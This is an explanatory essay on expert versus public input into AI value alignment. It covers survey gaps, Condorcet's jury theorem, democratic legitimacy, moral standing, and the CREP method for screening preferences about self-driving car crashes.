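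Pew's and Brauner's expert surveys are best read as descriptive models of AI researchers, not as normative models. They measure how the outlooks of two groups differ, and neither group was chosen for its knowledge of ethics or law. A computer scientist may know more than a bus driver about what AI systems can do, but that doesn't make them an authority on who should bear the risks. Expertise in AI may also be insufficient for questions about AI minds. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares AI researchers' beliefs with the public's, and recommends also surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists because AI researchers may lack their theoretical frameworks.

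To compare a normative model directly with a descriptive one, researchers would have to give ethicists, lawyers and a random sample of the public the same crash cases and include equal treatment as a possible answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease question, which they put to philosophers and other academics, is a partial substitute for such a study. On that question, at least, phrasing affected people's answers far more than expertise did.

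### Gaps that come from the survey

A gap between experts and the public can have four causes: the way researchers asked the question, different beliefs about the facts, different interests, and different values. It makes sense to check the survey first, because a flaw in it can look like any of the other causes. Researchers can do this by changing the wording, the answer options or the sample and seeing whether the gap persists. If the survey created the gap, it should shrink or disappear.

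Roser compared five recent American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one, and only 9 per cent gave a positive view in Pew's and Gallup's surveys. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm and 55 per cent expected the reverse. Because the share of positive answers varied almost fourfold, a designer can't rely on any one percentage, but can rely on the finding that more people were negative than positive, which held in all five surveys.

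In Pew's surveys, 38 per cent of both experts and the public chose the middle option, so it can't explain the gap between them. The high share of men among the experts might explain some of it. Men were more excited about AI than women in both groups, and the figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. Among the experts, 53 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women were more excited than concerned. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 42 per cent instead of 47, and the gap with the public about 31 points instead of 36, which is still very large.

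Comparisons between separate surveys are much less reliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked beforehand, gave a median probability of about 50 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median of 5 per cent. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the organisers had added a phrase about "unimpeded" progress to the question, and people picked from ranges instead of typing a number. AI had also progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys. Any of these could explain part of the tenfold difference, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

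Recruitment can affect a survey's results even more than question wording. Roser cites an opt-in online poll in which a fifth of young Americans appeared to regard the Holocaust as a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3 per cent agreed. Brauner and colleagues sampled the public more carefully than the experts. A survey company recruited members of the public to resemble the German population. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and published email addresses, and asked them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 people in the expert sample, 62 described themselves as well-informed or as having only basic knowledge, rather than as experts.

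Experts and the public sometimes answer different questions because they understand a word differently. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public. Seventy-four per cent of the public strongly believed that AI models can't be creative, compared with 32 per cent of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of existing ideas as creative, whereas others may require intention or experience. If so, the two groups could still agree about what the models do. Researchers could test this by replacing "creative" with each definition in turn.

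### Beliefs about what AI will do

People with the same values will favour different rules if they expect different consequences. Pew found that 51 per cent of AI experts, but only 19 per cent of the public, thought AI would drive better than people. Two people who both want fewer deaths could reasonably disagree about whether to allow self-driving cars on the road soon if one expects the cars to prevent crashes and the other expects them to cause more.

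Researchers can test for this by stipulating the disputed fact. For example, they could ask both groups whether a city should allow self-driving cars if the cars cause half as many deaths as human drivers. If the gap disappears, it came from beliefs about safety. If it remains, the groups must disagree about something else, such as who is to blame when a machine kills someone. Some respondents may not accept the stipulation, so the researchers should also ask whether they found it believable.

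Brauner and colleagues asked respondents how positive or negative each development would be *assuming* that it came true. The experts' answers were still 16 points more positive than the public's, so disagreement about whether the developments will happen does not fully explain the gap.

Their data also help to separate what people perceive from how much weight they give it. They fitted a formula to each group's ratings, with 1 standing for the top of the scale:

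experts' overall value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public's overall value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Benefit counts about three times as much as risk for the experts, but only about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues treat this as an important difference, and it does look like a difference in values. It explains almost none of the average gap, though, as becomes clear from putting each group's average ratings into the other group's formula:

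| | Experts' formula | Public's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of risk and benefit | −4 | 0 |
| Public's ratings of risk and benefit | −20 | −20 |

If the public kept its weights but saw the same risks and benefits as the experts, its verdict would rise from −20 to about 0, slightly above the experts' verdict. If it adopted the experts' weights but kept its perceptions, its verdict would stay at −20. The public and the experts in this survey therefore disagree mostly about how risky and useful AI is, rather than about how to weigh risk against usefulness.

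However, those perceptions depend on people's values and circumstances as well as their factual beliefs. Whether an AI judge would be "useful" depends partly on what someone wants from a court. The risk question was about risk "for yourself personally", so two people could agree on everything AI will do and still answer differently if one is more likely to lose a job.

### Who stands to gain or lose

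Differing interests are an obvious explanation for the gap between experts and the public on job losses. AI creates demand for AI researchers, while other workers fear it will replace them. Researchers can test this explanation by comparing people who have similar knowledge of AI but different stakes in it. McClain and colleagues found that 60 per cent of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. The two groups had similar views on whether the government could regulate AI effectively, so the university experts weren't just more distrustful in general.

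The difference between university and company researchers is consistent with self-interest, but doesn't prove it. People who distrust companies may choose universities, and company employees may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see. Following the same researchers as they change jobs would be a better test.

Loakman and Lin found a similar pattern on copyright. Among practitioners, 31 per cent thought companies should be able to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Loakman and Lin raise the possibility of a conflict of interest, since practitioners who can build products faster may earn more or advance their careers, while many other workers fear being replaced. They also mention reasons unrelated to practitioners' pay, namely that finding and paying every rights holder is slow and expensive, and that a strict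 rule could put companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries with looser laws.

Self-interest can't fully explain the responses, because 64 per cent of the practitioners opposed training without consent even though many of them might benefit from it. It would help to know whether practitioners who work only with licensed data are less favourable to the practice, and whether members of the public who own no copyrights are more favourable. The percentages are rough, since Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and their respondents may be unusual in other ways.

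Fear of losing one's own job doesn't fully explain the public's pessimism either. In Pew's 2026 survey, about half or more of every age group were more concerned than excited about AI, including people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired. They may worry about their children's jobs, but that is a less selfish interest.

### Disagreements about values

If experts and the public still disagree after researchers have improved the questions, got both groups to agree on the facts and compared their interests, they probably disagree about values. But researchers who reach this conclusion only by elimination may have missed another cause. They can test it more directly by describing a case in which the facts are certain and the respondent has nothing at stake, asking for a verdict and a reason, and then presenting the other side's reason. People who disagree about values should be able to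 accept all the same facts and still reject each other's conclusion.

The dispute over age comes close to passing this test. The commission forbade distinctions by age because it held that differences in remaining years of life must not affect whom a car spares, not because it doubted that a child usually has more years left than an elderly woman. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the public's view either, since older users of the Moral Machine also preferred to spare the young. The survey's lack of an equal-treatment option explains some of the clash. The remaining disagreement is probably about whether having more life ahead gives someone a stronger claim to be saved.

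Even here, a legal expert and the public may differ less in their values than their answers suggest. The commentator for the Science Media Center added that the German constitution forbids discriminatory legislation, whatever the public wants. Someone who gives that answer is describing the law, and may privately want the car to spare the child. Researchers who survey lawyers should therefore ask both what the law permits and what it ought to permit. Only the second answer is comparable with the public's views on what a car should do.

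The distinction affects what a designer should do about the gap. Better crash statistics might settle a dispute about whether self-driving cars are safer, but not one about whether age should count. And if the public would accept a ban on using age once a survey offered equal treatment as an option, the designer has no conflict to resolve.

### Whether information closes the gap

If the public disagrees with experts only because it knows less, then informing people should bring their views closer to those of experts. Comparisons between better- and worse-informed people give mixed support for this. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about self-driving cars trusted them more and therefore saw less risk in them, and other research linking familiarity with AI to greater trust. They also cite Lee and colleagues, who found that people with more education, more interest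 in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier.

Older debates about technology also suggest that knowledge only partly explains how people perceive risk. Brauner and colleagues describe a nanotechnology survey of 375 laypeople and 46 experts, in which differences in the two groups' risk perceptions reflected value judgements as well as gaps in knowledge. In research on nuclear waste, attitudes and moral values shaped people's sense of risk more than cognitive factors did. By contrast, the public and experts often agree about hurricanes, particularly where hurricanes are common. Few people benefit from hurricanes, and people in the areas they hit soon learn their effects.

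People choose what to learn about, which weakens all such comparisons. Someone who already likes AI is more likely to study it, so familiarity may result from trust rather than cause it. A *deliberative poll* avoids much of this problem. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts with opposing views, and then survey them again. A second random sample that receives no briefing shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. A citizens' assembly works similarly but usually lasts longer and ends with recommendations.

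To find out whether the gap narrows, the researchers would also have to ask experts the same questions both times. Pew found that 56 per cent of the public and 25 per cent of AI experts are highly concerned about job losses. Suppose that after a weekend of briefings by economists and trade unionists, the public's figure falls to 46 per cent, while that of an unbriefed sample stays at 56. If the experts attend the same briefings and their figure rises to 31 per cent, the gap shrinks from 31 points to 15. About half of the original gap would then have depended on what people had heard and discussed, and 6 of the 16 points by which it narrowed would have come from what the experts learned.

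Pew and Brauner and colleagues did not brief their respondents and survey them again, so their results can't show how much of either gap would remain after a briefing. A public event is no substitute for a deliberative poll because its attendees select themselves. The Harvard audience, for example, started with unusually high estimates.

The gap could narrow without participants having learned the truth, if they deferred to confident speakers or the briefing left out the strongest argument on one side. Researchers can check for this by testing what participants know before and after the briefing, varying who gives it, and asking again a few months later. If people's factual answers improve but their verdict on age stays the same, ignorance of those facts probably didn't cause it. A change in verdict with no change in factual answers may mean that they heard a better moral argument or just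 gave in to the group.

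## Who should supply which input

Suppose that people learn everything experts can tell them about crashes and still want cars to spare the child, while an expert panel still wants cars to ignore age. The designer must then choose whose answer to use. Supporters of experts argue that experts know more and can protect people whom a majority would sacrifice. Supporters of the public argue that people know what is good for them, that large groups judge well, and that anyone who has to live under a rule should have a say in it. Most of these arguments support letting a group supply some inputs of a preference model but not others.

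### What experts can offer

Experts can often foresee a rule's consequences. A respondent may spare a child because she has more years left to live, without noticing that the same reason favours a healthy adult over one with cancer. An ethicist would probably notice, and a crash investigator could add that a swerving car may lose control and hit somebody else.

Cavaliere, Devolder and Giubilini (2019), in *Regulating Genome Editing*, describe a strong version of the expert approach, which they call elitist. They model it on the work of Joshua Greene, a psychologist who distinguishes fast, intuitive moral judgements from slow, reasoned ones. Greene thinks communities clash because their intuitions differ. He argues that if people set those intuitions aside, they could all accept that everyone matters equally and that happiness matters to everyone, and that these two principles together lead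 to utilitarianism. Experts could then work out which regulation would produce the most happiness without asking people what they want.

But Cavaliere and colleagues point out that Kantians also claim to base ethics on reason, and they reach different conclusions. Careful reasoning can show that an answer is muddled without showing which moral theory a self-driving car should follow.

Experts might also protect minorities. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, so a fair procedure can still produce a bad rule. For example, if most voters drive and few cycle, the majority could vote to give cyclists' lives very little weight, and a panel of experts that doesn't depend on their votes could refuse to adopt that rule.

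A small panel can also leave out a minority such as the cyclists. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population and an official draws fourteen panel members at random, the chance that none belongs to the group is 49 per cent (0.95^14). A random survey of a thousand people would include about fifty members of the group. They would still lose a majority vote, so a minority needs both a way to be heard and a limit on what the majority can do to it.

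### Harris's objection to sampling preferences

The philosopher John Harris thinks it is a mistake to ask the public whom a car should kill. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the team behind the Moral Machine and rejects every step. In his account, they find out what "public morality" prefers and use this to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. They presume that the public's agreement makes those solutions morally acceptable, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare or condemn people outside them.

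In *The Moral Status of So-Called Moral Machines*, a talk based on the same paper, Harris (2019) explains that a preference about a moral dilemma becomes a moral judgement only when somebody weighs the considerations that create the dilemma and gives reasons for favouring one outcome. Majorities can be wrong about moral judgements, just as they can be wrong about science. Harris compares the survey to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which shape they would prefer.

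Harris also argues that the survey ignores the law. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy to stay alive. The case established that necessity does not excuse killing an innocent person, and Harris doubts that a survey could overturn it. However, Dudley and Stephens chose their victim on the spot, whereas an engineer writes software before anyone knows who will be in the crash. The German commission thought this difference important. A note to *The Immoral Machine* acknowledges that an English court accepted necessity in 2000, when it allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins although one would die. The court limited its ruling to that case.

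The objection about preferences is stronger, but it only partly applies to Awad and colleagues, who accepted that policymakers could depart from the public's view. The objection also leaves considerable room for public opinion. Harris borrows from Ronald Dworkin, who had criticised the judge Patrick Devlin for wanting the law to enforce popular moral opinion. Dworkin agreed that the community's morality mattered and objected only to Devlin's "idea of what counts as the community's morality". On this view, the conclusions of citizens who have heard the arguments and can explain their answers might count, but a million clicks made without reasons don't, and neither would an expert's vote given without reasons.

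### Whether anyone is a moral expert

Cavaliere and colleagues describe moral experts as people who know the rival moral theories well and can use them to weigh conflicting values. They leave open what role such people should have. People can learn the theories and an examiner can test their knowledge, but skill at weighing values is harder to certify because people who know all the theories still disagree about the result.

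Even if some people weigh values better, others have to be able to recognise them. We can't test a verdict about whom a car should spare the way we can test an engineer's calculations, by seeing whether the bridge stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a related argument by the philosopher David Estlund. He accepts that some citizens may be more competent than others, but thinks nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people they would rule could rightly object. A university degree, for instance, might be a poor guide to a person's judgement. The experiments in which philosophers' verdicts changed with the order of the cases support this caution.

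In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) adds that moral philosophers often follow an intuition to an extreme conclusion. His example is David Benatar, who argues that causing people to exist can harm them but can't benefit them, and concludes that people should stop having children and let humanity die out. Few philosophers agree with Benatar, but his case suggests that years of reflection can take someone further from a view that others could accept. An unusual view may be correct, as the early opponents of slavery showed, but a minister choosing a panel has no neutral way to tell which unusual views are correct.

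Relying on experts can also reduce the public's trust in them. Cavaliere and colleagues cite critics who argued that governments and scientists misunderstood people's worries about genetically modified food, and that this contributed to weak support for the technology and wider mistrust of science. This is a reason to listen to the public even if the experts were right about the food.

### Whether people know their own good

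One argument for democratic approaches is that experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups, while people in those groups are unlikely to disadvantage themselves if they have a say. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible, but ask supporters to compare actual risks instead of assuming that experts will be biased and the public won't. Supporters also have to answer critics who cite votes, such as Brexit, in which people seemed to act against their own interests.

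The argument is most convincing when a question concerns only the person who answers it. A wheelchair user knows better than most engineers what it is like when a car edges forward before she has finished crossing. But she doesn't necessarily know how a near miss feels to a cyclist, and in a crash one person's interests compete with another's. So knowing your own good gives you a strong claim to describe how a rule affects you, but a weaker claim to balance your interests against a stranger's.

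### Condorcet's jury theorem

A different argument for asking many people is that their mistakes may cancel out. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the best-known version in 1785. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If all voters are equally likely to be right, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

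With three voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, all three are right in 16.6 per cent of cases (0.55³), and exactly two are right in 40.8 per cent (3 × 0.55² × 0.45). The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. For any odd number of voters *n*, the formula adds up the probabilities of every possible correct majority:

P(majority correct) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

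| Number of voters | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 members of the public | 55% | About 84% |
| 11 experts | 70% | About 92% |
| 1,001 members of the public | 55% | Over 99% |
| 101 members of the public | 45% | About 16% |

A majority vote among eleven good experts is more likely to be right than one among 101 voters who are each right slightly more than half the time. About 200 such voters would match the experts, and 1,001 would do better. Adding voters helps only if they are right more than half the time. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right.

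Real voters also tend to make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but their errors can still have a common cause, such as the same evidence or way of thinking about a problem. In an invented example, a misleading news report reaches everyone in one case out of five. Voters are right 65 per cent of the time without the report and 15 per cent with it, so their average is still 55 per cent. But the majority of 101 voters is almost always right without the report and almost always wrong with it, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time. A million voters would do no better, because the report would still reach all of them in one case out of five.

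The same applies to experts. If all eleven learned from the same professor and always agree, the panel is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as any one member. A minister who wants a reliable panel should choose people likely to make different mistakes, even if some are slightly less competent. Discussion can help by letting members share evidence, but it also makes their remaining errors more alike.

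### What a correct answer would be

Condorcet's theorem applies only if one option is correct independently of the vote. Whether a wider gap would kill fewer cyclists has a correct answer in this sense. It is much less clear that the same is true of how many old women's lives outweigh a child's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says an answer could be correct because it follows from standards a society already shares. But those standards would have to exist before the vote and be definite enough to settle the question, and a society still arguing about age may not have such standards.

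Steingrüber and Baum argue that supporters of democratic approaches usually start from uncertainty about whether moral questions have correct answers, so they can't easily rely on a theorem that presupposes such answers. Seth Baum makes a similar point about the wisdom of crowds. Anyone who claims that a crowd gives better answers needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, but people who think designers shouldn't impose their own values are trying to avoid choosing such a standard.

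The theorem is therefore a good reason to consult many people about facts, because the same standard of correctness applies to everyone. It gives much less support to a vote on weights, so the public's claim to set them needs a different basis.

### Filling the gap in justification

That claim could be political. Steingrüber and Baum argue that because experts can't prove their rule is correct, its justification has a gap, and people who have to live with the rule may ask why they should accept the experts' opinion over their own. Democratic approaches try to fill the gap by giving everyone the rule affects a say in it. The rule might still be mistaken, but the people who made it would have an answer to that question.

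Imposing a rule on people who had no say in it could be wrong because it gives some people illegitimate authority over others. Someone with authority can give others a reason to act by telling them to, as a teacher can with pupils. It could also be wrong because it illegitimately coerces people by restricting their freedom to act as they want, as a police officer can. Steingrüber and Baum consider coercion the stronger objection, because AI systems often restrict people without giving them orders. For example, a car that won't go above a certain speed restricts its driver without commanding them to slow down. If this is coercion, the people who wrote the rule are responsible for it, and the car is only the means they use.

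To show that coercion is a reason to prefer democratic approaches to expert ones, their supporters have to establish four things:

1. People who choose an AI system's constraints can coerce its users through them.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Expert approaches can't prevent the illegitimate coercion.

None of these is easy to establish. Whether a system coerces its users depends on what alternatives they have. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can switch to another assistant or go to a butcher, just as someone in a vegan supermarket can shop elsewhere. The refusal would become coercive if everybody had to use that assistant to buy food.

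The wrongness of coercion is also hard to infer from uncertainty about values, because it is itself a value judgement. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that we may be more certain about coercion than about most moral questions. But experts might then have a justification that doesn't require certainty, using a rule called *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which weights each moral theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be right.

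Suppose a panel sees a 60 per cent chance that age should count, in which case favouring the child is 5 points better than ignoring age. It sees a 40 per cent chance that distinguishing by age is a grave wrong, in which case favouring the child is 20 points worse. The expected value of favouring the child is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5, so the car should ignore age even though the panel thinks age probably should count. This is a reasoned way to act under uncertainty, but people who reject the panel's probabilities or points have little reason to accept the result.

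Democratic procedures need justifying too. A vote assumes that everyone should count equally, and a deliberation assumes rules about who may speak. Some of the people affected could reasonably reject those assumptions. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with very different values may agree only on minimal principles, such as "cars shouldn't kill needlessly". Such principles are too vague to program, so somebody has to add details, and people who disagree with those details can again complain of coercion.

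Finally, experts could prevent coercion by making sure users can always choose between systems with different values. This reply works much better for shopping assistants than for cars, because a pedestrian can't choose which car hits her. Strictly speaking, the car's designers harmed her rather than coerced her, but she has at least as good a complaint if they decided how much risk she should bear without asking her or anyone who represents her. Users also lose their choice when a legislature adopts a public rule, such as the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, because every manufacturer has to follow it.

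The case for giving people a say is strongest when a rule binds everyone or a system puts bystanders at risk, and weakest for one chatbot among many that users can easily leave. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that expert and democratic approaches may each be insufficient alone, and that society should also prevent any one AI system, or many systems with the same values, from dominating.

### Who has standing

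A designer who wants to give everyone affected a say must still decide who that includes. Seth Baum uses a car's ordinary driving style to show why this decision matters. Fast driving saves the passengers time, while slower driving saves energy and reduces pollution. He cites a study in which the energy a self-driving car used per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on its programming. A car that learns how to drive from its owner draws only on the owner's preferences, so it will probably drive faster than the neighbours would like.

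A national vote would include the neighbours but exclude people abroad, whom the car's emissions also affect. Including everybody on Earth would still leave out some of those with the most at stake:

- **Children.** About a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum wrote, and elections routinely exclude them. He thinks this may matter little if their parents can vote, since parents usually care about their children's future.
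- **Future people.** They could vastly outnumber the living, who tend to value the future less than the present. A system that follows only living people's values could use up resources that later generations need.
- **Animals.** Robots already manage livestock in some places. If they learn only from farm managers, they may continue or worsen the animals' suffering. If they also learn from how the animals behave, they may treat them better, but produce less food.

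Future people and cows can't answer a survey, so Baum suggests using proxies, who try to work out what those they represent would want. A proxy for cows needs to know a lot about cows, so extending standing beyond living adults brings experts back into a procedure that was supposed to replace them. Proxies also gain a great deal of power if they speak for a group that outnumbers everyone else.

People with standing don't all need the same influence. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, but note that those it affects more may deserve more weight. They want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set these weights, though somebody would still have to choose the council.

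A democratic procedure can't decide from scratch who belongs to it. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which began in the United States and other countries when men voted to extend the vote to women. An electorate can vote to include people it has excluded, but until it does, those people depend on the existing voters. Designers therefore have to initially choose who has standing and defend that choice.

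Experts face much the same choice. A panel of utilitarians has to decide whether to count the welfare of future people and animals, even if it never consults the public. Baum thinks these decisions may matter more than whether a system follows experts or society. He seems to be right about driving style, since an expert and a voter who both care about future generations would probably program more similar cars than two experts who disagree about whether those generations matter.

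### Starting from shared public values

People who disagree about particular rules may still agree on more general values. John Nelson proposes starting from these values in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). He uses policy scholar Barry Bozeman's term *public values* for a society's near-consensus on citizens' rights, their obligations and the principles that governments should follow. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90 per cent supported values including freedom of speech, equal access to civil rights, gender equality and physical safety. Over 80 per cent supported privacy and the protection of minority interests.

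Nelson argues that such values change slowly, but people's opinions of a new technology may change quickly as they learn about it. He recommends that citizens learn about AI, discuss it and work out how it relates to these values. Governments could then use the values to decide which effects of AI to monitor and regulate. The values he lists include civil liberties, equal rights, public safety, widely shared prosperity and environmental health.

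People agree easily at this level, though, because they don't have to choose between the values. Nelson accepts that people disagree about what public values mean in particular cases, but he replies that a society has already worked out at least part of what they require through its constitution, statutes and court decisions.

This makes public values more useful for constraints than for weights. Overwhelming support for gender equality is consistent with banning cars from considering pedestrians' gender in a crash, and most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys also wanted cars to ignore it. But an engineer can't use support for public safety to decide how to divide a risk between a passenger and a cyclist, because both are members of the public. Equality also doesn't clearly settle the argument about age, because someone can value everyone equally and still think that a child should have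 the chance to grow old.

Voters who might treat a minority badly in a particular case may still support a general rule that protects minorities. An expert or judge who enforces that rule is holding the public to its own commitment, which is easier to justify than overruling the public on the basis of a theory it never accepted.

### Whose claim is strongest for each input

Experts have the strongest claim to supply the *facts*, such as how often a car's sensors mistake a child for a short adult or how many more cyclists would die if cars passed closer to them. These questions have correct answers, and later evidence can show when an expert got one wrong. Members of the public can also supply facts about their own lives. A blind pedestrian, for example, may know that a quiet electric car is most dangerous at a junction where engineers didn't think to test it.

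The public has a slightly better claim than experts to propose features. Fourteen people are more likely than fourteen thousand to overlook an important feature. Omitting an important feature is also a worse mistake than including an irrelevant one, because an irrelevant feature can be given a weight of zero but an omitted one can't be given any weight. Experts should then check whether the car can detect each feature and whether the feature would act as a proxy for something the rules forbid considering, as a walking stick might for age.

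A majority in a survey has a weak claim to set *constraints*, because one purpose of a constraint is to protect people from majorities. A panel of ethicists has no special authority to set them, since it can't show that its preferred theory is correct. Citizens acting through a constitution or legislature have the best claim, because they can commit to general principles before anyone knows who will benefit in a particular crash. Courts and experts can then work out what those principles rule out. Where the principles leave a question open, as they may with age, experts should present their arguments to the legislature rather than claim that their expertise establishes a ban.

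Within those limits, *weights* should come mainly from the people who will bear the risks. Nobody can demonstrate how much a passenger's safety should count against a cyclist's, and the people on the road bear the consequences of whatever weight the designer chooses. The claim to choose weights belongs to cyclists and pedestrians as much as to car buyers, and also to proxies for people who can't speak for themselves. Experts should make sure that everyone understands what a weight would do, but they have no comparable claim to choose it.

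*Final approval* combines a factual question with a political one. Bachmann and colleagues propose that stakeholders agree in advance on the standards a system must meet before anyone uses it. They suggest taking the median of people's proposed thresholds, so that an extreme proposal has little effect. If five groups would accept at most 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50 serious errors per million journeys, the threshold is 2, and would still be 2 if the last group had asked for 5,000. Experts are best placed to test whether the car meets the standard. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, should decide whether to allow it onto public roads, because voters can remove legislators who decide badly, but not an ethics panel, a survey sample or a carmaker.

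## Screening public preferences against ethical theories

If the public supplies the weights, they may reflect its prejudices. Someone therefore has to decide which preferences to keep, for a better reason than disliking the others. Savulescu and colleagues first proposed a procedure for this in 2019 and developed it in 2021 as *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (CREP). Under CREP, policymakers collect the public's preferences, discard those that seem to result from bias or poor sampling, and test the rest against several ethical theories. A common preference should shape policy if most of the theories support it, but policymakers should ignore it if most oppose it, however popular it is.

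### From one person's judgements to the public's

The name comes from a method that the philosopher John Rawls outlined in 1951. In *reflective equilibrium*, a person starts with considered judgements about particular cases and looks for general principles that fit them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, the person revises one of them, and continues until the judgements and principles all fit together. For example, someone might think that a car should spare a child rather than an old woman, but also that all lives count equally. They could resolve the conflict by giving up the judgement about the car, or by deciding that equality means giving everyone a fair chance of a full life.

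Two people who start from different judgements can each reach a coherent view and still disagree, which doesn't help a government that needs one policy. Savulescu and colleagues therefore replace the individual's judgements with data about the public's. They also make the adjustment between judgements and theories one-way. Policymakers check how well a common preference about cars fits utilitarianism and its rivals, but they don't revise those theories to fit the preference, so "equilibrium" is a slightly misleading word for the result. The outcome is a policy for one technology rather than a complete moral outlook.

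### The procedure

CREP has roughly five steps:

1. Researchers collect the public's preferences, usually with large surveys.
2. They screen out answers that reflect a skewed sample, a misunderstanding, a passing mood, or the order and wording of the questions.
3. Where possible, citizens' juries or assemblies discuss the issue, to clarify what people mean and which principles they rely on.
4. A smaller group, which may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and lay people, tests the remaining preferences against ethical theories and professional guidelines, and recommends a policy.
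5. Democratic institutions decide whether to adopt it.

Screening also involves checking whether people do what they say. Savulescu and colleagues suggest using small studies of behaviour to correct large surveys of opinion. In their example, fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Such corrections can easily go wrong. Replacing 45 per cent with 90 would correct too much, because women who would continue the pregnancy in any case have less reason to take a diagnostic test, so those who receive the diagnosis probably aren't typical of all pregnant women.

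The group in the fourth step needs a list of theories. It could use principles popular with the public, which would make the policy more legitimate, or theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the second option because popular principles can be as bad as popular preferences. However, they would give little weight to a theory unrelated to what the public thinks.

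They give two reasons for caring how many theories support a preference. If utilitarians and Kantians can both accept a policy, the government can justify it to more people. And since nobody knows which theory is correct, a policy that fits several is safer than a policy that fits only one.

### Four preferences about crashes

Savulescu and colleagues try out the procedure on three preferences from the Moral Machine's findings: sparing more lives, younger people and women. They add disability, which the Moral Machine did not cover, because earlier research had found that people put non-disabled patients first even when the disability was mild. The table summarises how the three theories treat each feature.

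| | Kantians | Contractualists | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | Don't count them | Save more | Save more |
| Youth | Ignore it | Probably favour the young if the difference is large | Favour the young |
| Sex | Ignore it | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Disability | Ignore it | Perhaps count it if very severe | Count it only if it reduces well-being |

The *Kantian* view is that human dignity rules out sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Savulescu and colleagues treat the German ban on personal features as an example. One version holds that everyone in danger should have an equal chance of survival, and another that the car should stay on course rather than swerve into someone who was not involved. Neither version gives weight to the number of victims.

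*Utilitarians* save more people because this usually preserves more well-being, and favour the young because they have more of it ahead of them. Whether utilitarians should count disability depends on how it affects well-being. Disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, although many people assume that disability makes life much worse. Most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled.

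In the simplified version of Rawls's theory that Savulescu and colleagues use, *contractualists* ask which rule people would choose from behind what Rawls called a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in the crash. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) gives the example of a rescuer who can reach either one sailor or five. Someone who could turn out to be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of survival if the rescuer always saves the larger group, but only 1/2 if the rescuer tosses a coin. The same reasoning favours a 20-year-old over a 60-year-old, because the younger person stands to gain about 60 years of life and the older one about 20, but it gives no reason to prefer either sex.

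The preference for sparing women fails the screening because all three theories oppose it. The preference for saving more lives passes because two theories and a large majority of the public support it. Preferences about age and disability need more deliberation and evidence. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that perhaps only large differences should count, so that a car would spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

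CREP tests each feature separately, so it doesn't settle what to do when two approved features conflict. Suppose the car can spare either a child with 70 years left or two elderly women with 10 years each. Behind the veil, a person has a 2/3 chance of surviving if the car spares the women and 1/3 if it spares the child. But sparing the child gives that person an average of about 23 more years (70 ÷ 3), compared with about 7 for sparing the women (20 ÷ 3). A contractualist who wants the best chance of survival will spare the women, and one who wants the most years will spare the child. An engineer can learn from CREP that numbers and perhaps age may count, but in this form it doesn't show how much weight to give each.

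### The lifeboat study

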